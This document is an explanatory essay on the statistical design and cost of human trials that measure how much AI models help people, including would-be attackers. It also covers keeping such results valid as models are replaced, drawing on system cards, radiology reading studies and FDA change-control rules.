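In April 2026, Anthropic included two more biology trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that reports its tests of the model. According to *Section 2*, a page of notes on the card, participants in one trial averaged 4.3 critical errors in their laboratory protocols with the new model, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so a difference of about one error between groups may be due to chance.

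Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a defensive exercise. Five biologists with doctorates each spent 16 hours working with an AI specialist on how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher on average, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

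The exercise provides little evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic describes no teams that worked without the model, so the generalists might have done nearly as well without it. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task was impossible without the model, but METR's developers also believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down. There were also too few teams for any ranking to be statistically significant. With two specialist teams and three generalist ones, the specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in ten.

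Anthropic also asked experts to rate how much the model would help an attacker, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating from biology experts was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Such ratings can identify what a model is good at, but when three raters disagree this much, the overall result depends heavily on which experts the developer asked.

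The card does not give the total number of experts or the teams' scores. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* suggests there may have been fewer than ten experts. Its outside reviewers agree with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but criticize the lack of any disclosed outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

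It is reasonable to keep the tasks and the best answers secret, because publishing them could help an attacker. That risk doesn't justify withholding the number of participants, how researchers assigned them to groups, or the confidence intervals. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues propose that the strength of a causal claim should depend on how far others can check it. For dangerous material, an independent reviewer could inspect the full records and publish only a verdict on whether they support the developer's claim.

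### Problems that researchers report

Many trials are never made public, so Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had run them. They contacted 53 researchers in the summer of 2025, and 16 took part, only one of whom worked for an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, and the team reported them in a revised version of their paper in May 2026. Seven of the studies were about misuse, and the researchers expected that three would never be published because of security or commercial concerns. The studies had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with the median of 110 mentioned earlier.

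The researchers described several problems that could distort the measured uplift. They also proposed most of the remedies in the table, while the middle column follows from how each problem works.

| Problem | Likely effect on measured uplift | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some routes to harm | Too low if AI helps more with other routes | Shared libraries of tasks; scores for parts of tasks |
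| The control group has unsuitable tools | Too low if those tools include AI; too high if they are worse than an attacker's | Agreed conventions; a clear account of what the AI replaces |
| Participants are stand-ins for attackers | Either | Realistic incentives; clear limits on the claims |
| Participants differ in skill with AI | Too low if attackers are more skilled | Training; tests of skill; stratified randomization |
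| People in the control group use AI | Too low | Locked-down computers; separate groups; a chance to admit it without penalty |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Too high if those without it give up | Blinded scoring and analysis |

Researchers have to limit which routes to harm they test, since an attack can involve many steps and each step may have several solutions. Low uplift on one route doesn't show that uplift is low on the others, and attackers can choose the route where the AI helps most. Averaging over routes can understate the danger. If AI adds nothing on four routes and 20 points on a fifth, the average uplift is 4 points, but an attacker who knows which route to take gains 20. Researchers should report the uplift for each route separately, although the highest of several noisy estimates will tend to be too high.

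The control group in the Active Site trial may have had less help than a real attacker without AI. Participants could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. This separated the effect of AI from help given by other people, but a real attacker might ask a stranger for help under a false pretext. A trial that gave both groups every realistic tool, and only one group AI as well, would be closer to the choice a real attacker faces, but it would be harder to supervise.

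Participants who stand in for attackers differ from real attackers in motive as well as skill. A student paid by the hour may stop when a task becomes tedious, while a committed attacker may keep trying for months. A large bonus for success could reduce this difference. Attackers may also have accomplices, and a trial in which everyone works alone can't show whether AI would help a group more or less than it helps one person.

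Removing people who break the rules, which some researchers suggest as a way to deal with contamination, can undo the randomization. Hong and colleagues instead kept everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis. Four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them in a follow-up check did not change the conclusions.

Participants' expectations are harder to deal with, because participants know whether they have a chatbot. If having an AI gives a novice the confidence to attempt an attack, that is real uplift, and a trial that removed this effect would underestimate the risk. But if people in the control group give up because others got the AI, they create a difference between the groups that wouldn't exist outside the trial. In the Active Site trial, both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which suggests that disappointment in the control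 group was not a major problem.

### Novices or experts?

Critics argue that trials of novices miss the help that matters most. Experts know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time novices can complete a whole workflow, people with partial training may have been using AI for years to fill gaps in their knowledge. Past attackers often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

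Defenders of novice trials reply that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million would try to kill large numbers of people if they could, that would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of 200,000 Americans with doctorates in biology. AI would add more danger through experts only if the uplift per expert were over 1,500 times the uplift per novice. An uplift of 0.01 percentage points among novices, which is too small for any feasible trial to detect, would add as much danger as 15 points among experts.

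This calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to attack and would do equal damage. An expert might cause far more deaths, and the examples above show that experts can want to attack too. The larger number of novices also matters only if AI gives them some real chance of success. If they all still fail at a later step, such as obtaining materials, having more of them adds no danger. Their number is therefore a good reason to keep testing novices, though not a strong reason to leave out experts.

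Available results don't settle whether novices or experts gain more from AI, partly because the answer depends on the tasks. AI can't raise experts' success rate much on tasks that most of them can complete unaided, and only experts can show uplift on tasks so hard that novices fail even with help. Technical participants may have had less room to improve on RAND's easiest attack, which could explain why the estimated uplift there was larger for novices. To compare the groups fairly, researchers need tasks that span a wide range of difficulty.

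Developers already make separate judgements about the two groups. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, and another for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people with expertise.

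Experts are difficult to study because they are few, busy and expensive. Paskov and colleagues spoke to a researcher who used law students to study legal work because practising lawyers cost too much. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. A researcher with three years of laboratory experience and a professor with twenty may both count as experts, and in a small trial, chance could easily put most of the professors in one group. Randomizing a hundred or more experts would largely solve this imbalance, but few researchers can recruit that many.

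A crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar one without it, needs fewer people but risks carry-over from the first task to the second. Experts who don't have time for a long trial could do short tasks that each test a single bottleneck, although the results would not show whether they could complete the whole project.

### What radiology's methods can add

Researchers can get more information from a small number of experts by using a design from radiology's reading studies. Suppose they divide several routes to harm into steps, write a harmless stand-in task for each step, and draw 40 of these tasks at random. Each of 20 experts does eight tasks, four with AI and four without. Each task goes to four experts, two of whom have AI. The trial produces 160 results, and differences in the experts' skill and the tasks' difficulty largely cancel out when researchers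 compare the results with and without AI.

Researchers can analyse these results with the crossed random effects described earlier, so that the interval allows for chance in which experts and tasks were chosen. Most misuse trials have used too few tasks for that. In the earlier example, five tasks gave a margin of error of almost 19 points. With three tasks, the number of simulated attacks in the RAND trial, it would be about 37 points. The trial would support conclusions about those three attacks, but hardly any about attacks in general.

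Blinded scoring also works well in these tests when the outcome is physical, as in the Active Site trial. To score written plans blind, graders would need a plain list of the proposed steps, as in the chatbot studies described earlier. Researchers could plant errors in an AI's advice, as in the studies of automation bias, to measure how often novices and experts catch them. This would test Anthropic's observation in its September card that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

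Other parts of radiology's approach have no counterpart in research on misuse. Researchers can't sample attackers the way they can sample radiologists from a register. They can use statistics to generalize from participants to similar people, but they have to judge whether attackers are similar. They also can't reweight the results to match potential attackers, because nobody knows what share of them are novices, are skilled with AI or work in groups.

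The tasks have a similar limitation, because they are based on experts' ideas about how an attack might happen. Mammograms in a reading study come from real patients, and researchers can compare the mix of cases with a hospital's records. Drawing attack steps at random from the experts' list prevents researchers from favouring some steps, but the sample still can't include a route that nobody thought of.

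Above all, researchers can't ethically run a misuse trial in live use. They would have to give an unrestricted model to a random half of would-be attackers and measure the harm they cause, whereas the MASAI researchers could randomly assign women to screening with AI and wait to see who developed cancer. Researchers therefore can't check whether success in a misuse trial predicts success in a real attack. Miglioretti and colleagues could make that kind of check for radiologists by comparing their test scores with their clinical records. Developers can look for attempted misuse in usage records, and governments can track real attacks. But these records miss attackers who avoid detection, and they don't show what the same people would have done without AI.

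## What the studies cost, and what to do when the model is replaced

A trial's result applies to the version of the AI that people used, so researchers have to weigh the cost of a trial against how long that version will stay in use. The cost has these parts:

**Cost = participants' hours × pay + recruitment + reference standard + grading + follow-up + staff**

The largest parts depend on the design.

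| | Reading study | User trial | Trial in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' time | Readings × minutes × pay | People × hours × pay | Mostly part of normal work |
| Recruitment | A few expensive specialists | Many people, plus replacements for dropouts | Sites, staff and patients |
| Expert judgement | Settling the right answer to each case | Settling right answers, then grading responses | Judging reported harms |
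| Follow-up | Earlier patients' later records | Usually none | Phone calls, records or registries |
| Main cause of delay | The washout | Finding experts | Waiting for harm to occur |

### Two worked budgets

Take the earlier example of a fully crossed study with eight readers and 134 cases. Suppose radiologists earn $250 an hour, each reading takes two minutes, and staff cost $12,000 a month.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
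|---|---|---|
| Readings | 2,144 × 2 minutes | $17,900 |
| Training | 8 readers × 2 hours | $4,000 |
| Reference standard | 3 experts × 134 cases × 5 minutes | $8,400 |
| Finding and preparing cases | 134 × $100 | $13,400 |
| Staff | 3 months | $36,000 |
| Total | | $79,700 |

The readings account for less than a quarter of the total cost, so a split-plot layout that halved their number would save only about $9,000. Readings cost more in a large study. The 17,000 readings in the Singapore mammography study took about 294 hours, based on the average times reported, and would cost $74,000 at the same rate.

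Suppose researchers run a user trial to detect a 10-point average effect of a chatbot on the public's decisions. Under the earlier assumptions, they need 784 people. Each person spends half an hour on one of 40 scenarios. Members of the public earn $20 an hour and doctors $150, a recruitment company charges a fee of a third of participants' pay, and 15% of people drop out after being paid. Doctors spend 2.75 hours preparing each scenario, and two doctors grade each answer for three minutes. The second column is for a trial large enough to detect a 10-point difference between the chatbot's effects on the public and on doctors.

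| Item | 784 members of the public | 1,568 members of the public and 1,568 doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | $12,300 | $209,100 |
| Scenarios and right answers | $16,500 | $16,500 |
| Grading | $11,800 | $47,000 |
| Use of the AI | $200 | $800 |
| Staff (4 months) | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | $88,800 | $321,400 |

Paying doctors to take part accounts for more than half of the larger budget. Longer tasks also raise costs quickly. The 153 novices in the Active Site trial could each attend up to 156 hours of laboratory sessions. Paying them all $20 an hour for the full 156 hours would have cost about $477,000, before equipment. The same hours would have cost about $3.6 million at the rate METR first paid its software developers.

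In trials in live use, follow-up can be the largest cost. Two ten-minute calls to each of the 9,691 patients in the later Penda trial would have taken about 3,200 hours. The same calls to the 139,000 people needed to detect a meaningful difference would take about 46,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work for one person.

Repeating the smaller user trial with a new model would be cheaper, because the scenarios already exist. If it took staff only two months, a repeat would cost about $48,000, and four a year would cost $193,000. A leading AI developer could easily afford that. Time is the greater obstacle, since even this simple trial takes months and researchers have to recruit new participants each time. Rigorous studies of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion, according to Paskov and colleagues.

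### Why results go out of date

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, Opus 4.5 that November and Opus 4.6 the following February. RAND's cyberattack trial, which included Opus 4.1, ran from September 2025 to January 2026, so Opus 4.5 was released before the trial ended. The Oxford trial of medical advice took 18 months from its first participant to publication. MASAI took almost five years from the start of enrolment to its main result.

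A model can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a cybersecurity study had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. Suppose a chatbot raises correct decisions by 10 points before an update and by 4 points after it. If the update reaches everyone halfway through, the measured gain will be 7 points, which is correct for neither version. If it reaches some participants earlier than others, it may also be hard to separate differences between the versions from differences between the people.

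A company that builds a product on another developer's model may not control these updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists changes to the underlying model among the features that distinguish generative AI devices from traditional software. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* says that monitoring after sale may need to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own model.

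Even if the model stays the same, its users become more skilled and the control group's ordinary tools improve. These changes can hide a large rise in success rates. In an invented example, 50% of people succeed at a task with a search engine and 60% with a chatbot. Two years later, 70% succeed with a search engine that includes AI and 80% with a new chatbot. The measured benefit is 10 points both times, although the success rate with a chatbot has risen by 20 points. If the task is part of an attack, reporting only the difference between the groups would miss most of the added danger. Researchers should report success rates for both groups and compare them with a fixed baseline as well as with current tools.

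### Keeping the model, tasks or participants fixed

The simplest way to protect a trial from changes to the model is to use a frozen version, as Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend. The developer has to keep that version available throughout the study, with the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), safety filters and tools. CONSORT-AI, a reporting standard for clinical trials of AI, covers model versions and updates, but Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it is still designed for a fixed product. Even with a frozen model, the web pages a chatbot searches can change, and most people may be using a newer version by the time the results appear.

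Shared task libraries make it easier to compare studies of different models. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that several organizations could contribute tasks and split the cost. In the smaller user trial above, free scenarios would save less than a fifth of the budget, so comparability is the greater benefit. One researcher also suggested asking experts and decision-makers before a study what its possible results would mean in practice, which would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome finding later. A library's tasks become less useful over time, because they may leak into training data or become so easy that almost everyone succeeds with any model.

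A standing panel of participants saves time on recruitment. Researchers can keep randomly assigning its members to the current models or to work without AI, and add each new model when it comes out. Sharing a control group also reduces the number of participants needed. Three separate trials of 784 people each would need 2,352 people, but testing three models at the same time against one control group would need 1,568. If the models arrive at different times, researchers should compare each one only with controls from the same period, because the ordinary tools they use keep improving.

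The panel's members will gradually become more practised than the public, and those who stay may be the ones who like AI most. Regularly adding new members and comparing them with long-standing ones would show how much this affects the results. Members also need new scenarios each time.

### Reusing test cases

One way to manage a task library is to follow the FDA's rules for radiology software. The agency prefers new cases for each new algorithm and recommends strict limits when developers reuse old ones. If the algorithm hasn't changed, for example because the maker is only testing a new kind of on-screen mark, the same cases may be acceptable with new readers who don't know the previous results.

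The FDA also recommends retiring images from outdated equipment and keeping a log of every use of the test data. The log should record who used the data, under what conditions and with what results, including results the company never reported to the agency. The log makes it harder for a company to test many versions and submit only the best one.

When developers reuse some cases, the FDA wants separate results for the reused cases and the new ones. Suppose a new chatbot gets 84% of 300 reused scenarios right but only 72% of 100 new ones. The difference of 12 points, with a margin of error of about 10, suggests that the developer has tuned the chatbot to the old scenarios, although the new ones may be harder. Testing an older model that predates both sets would help check this, because it should show a similar gap if difficulty is the reason.

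These controls are harder to apply to a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because testers reveal each scenario to the developer when they send it. Testers would need either a contract that bars the developer from keeping or training on the scenarios, or a copy of the model to run on their own computers.

### Product releases and recorded conversations

Companies often release a product to some users before others. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that this was a cheap and underused opportunity for experiments, because the release would be staggered anyway. If the company chooses the order at random, the release becomes a staggered introduction like the one described earlier, with real users and real tasks.

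Such an experiment is misleading if the first group consists of volunteers or paying customers, who may differ from everyone else. Many releases also finish within days, while harm may take months to appear. The company's records may show what users typed but not what they did afterwards. Most importantly, the results arrive after some users have received the model, so the experiment can't show whether it was safe to release to them.

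Replaying old data through a new model is much faster. This works well for a scan, which stays the same whatever software analyses it. The FDA's questions for manufacturers who plan to update their devices include whether they will rerun earlier patients' data and tell people if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way.

A recorded conversation can only partly test a new model, because every user message after the first depends partly on the old model's replies. Suppose a user in the Oxford trial mentioned a terrible headache and the old chatbot recommended rest. A new chatbot might ask whether the headache came on suddenly, but the recording contains no answer. Researchers can compare the two models' replies to the first message, or to the same point in the conversation, but they can't find out what the user would have done next. A simulated user could supply the missing answer,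 but simulated patients did much better than real people in the Oxford study.

### Bridging studies

A *bridging study* compares the new model with the old one, so that researchers can still use an earlier trial that compared the old model with no AI:

**New model's effect = old model's effect + difference between new and old**

**Standard error = √(standard error of the old trial² + standard error of the bridging study²)**

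Suppose a trial of 784 people found that the old chatbot raised the share of correct decisions by 10 percentage points over no AI, with a standard error of 3.6. A bridging study then randomly assigns 400 people to the old or new chatbot and finds the new one 2 points better, with a standard error of 5. The new chatbot's estimated benefit over no AI is therefore 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 24. Repeating the full trial with the new chatbot would take about twice as many people as the bridging study but would reduce the margin of error from 12 points to 7.

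A crossover design, in which all 400 people use both chatbots on different scenarios, would reduce the bridging study's standard error to about 3 points if the correlation between one person's results is 0.3. The interval for the new chatbot's benefit would then run from about 3 to 21 points. Researchers can also test both models without users first, then concentrate on scenarios where their answers differ. They should still include some scenarios where the answers agree, because a clearer or more persuasive explanation can change what users do even if the advice is the same.

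Adding the two effects assumes that the old chatbot would still have the same benefit over people's usual tools. If search engines have improved enough to raise correct decisions by 8 points, the new chatbot's benefit over a search engine falls from 12 points to 4. A small control group without the chatbot would help detect a change that large, but it would make the study more expensive.

### Changes agreed in advance

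Makers of medical AI also want to update their products without repeating every study. The FDA lets them include a *predetermined change control plan* when they apply to sell a device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the maker can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the FDA's December 2024 version, a plan has three parts:

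1. A description of a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining the AI on new data or making it work with another brand of scanner.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the results it must achieve and how the maker will inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

The maker has to compare each modified version with both the original and the previous version, which helps prevent the gradual build-up of harm described earlier. If a change fails its test and the maker can't fix the problem, the maker records the failure and doesn't introduce the change. The FDA also suggests that makers consider whether testing on stored data is enough, or whether people need to use the modified device.

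A chatbot developer could make a similar commitment before a trial. For example, it could promise to repeat the full trial unless the new version makes severe errors no more often than the old one on unused scenarios and a bridging study rules out a rise of 2 percentage points or more in harmful decisions. If 10% of people make harmful decisions with either version, the bridging study would need about 7,000 people for an 80% chance of success, so a promise this strict can cost more than the original trial.

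The arrangement suits small updates better than new general-purpose models. The FDA expects changes to be specific, testable and within the device's intended use, but nobody can list in advance everything a new model will do differently. The agency has not yet settled how to handle this. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* invited comments until October 19, 2026 on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

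### When an old result still counts

Some findings can still hold after a model is replaced because they are mainly about people. Users in the Oxford trial often left out important symptoms, and people probably still do with newer chatbots. How often they end up with the wrong answer may change, though, because it also depends on the chatbot's questions.

Other findings are more likely to carry over to a new model if they showed harm than if they showed none. If an old model helped novices with part of an attack, a more capable one with the same safeguards will probably help them at least as much. A finding that the old model didn't help is only weak evidence that its replacement won't, as the AI agents that later solved RAND's challenges showed.

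Researchers can also combine a new model's error rate with user behaviour measured in an old trial, provided they check how much that behaviour would have to change to overturn the conclusion. In the earlier voting example, halving the chatbot's error rate cut first-time voters' lost votes by a fifth, assuming that they still acted wrongly on 10% of the questions the chatbot could answer correctly. The improvement would disappear if this share rose to just under 14%, perhaps because the new chatbot gave longer and more confusing answers, so a bridging study would need to rule out a rise that large.

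Developers should decide what would void a result before they test the replacement, when they have less reason to defend the old finding.

| What the old trial measured | Evidence that would void it for the new model |
|---|---|
| How often users accept the AI's errors | Its errors are more convincing, or users check its answers less often |
| How often users miss correct answers | It asks different questions, presents answers differently or has a new interface |
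| Benefit over people's usual tools | Those tools have improved, or people have become better at using them |
| Upper limit on help with an attack | It completes tasks that the old model's users could not, or its safeguards are weaker |
| Rate of harm in live use | Its users or tasks have changed, or monitoring finds a different rate or kind of harm |
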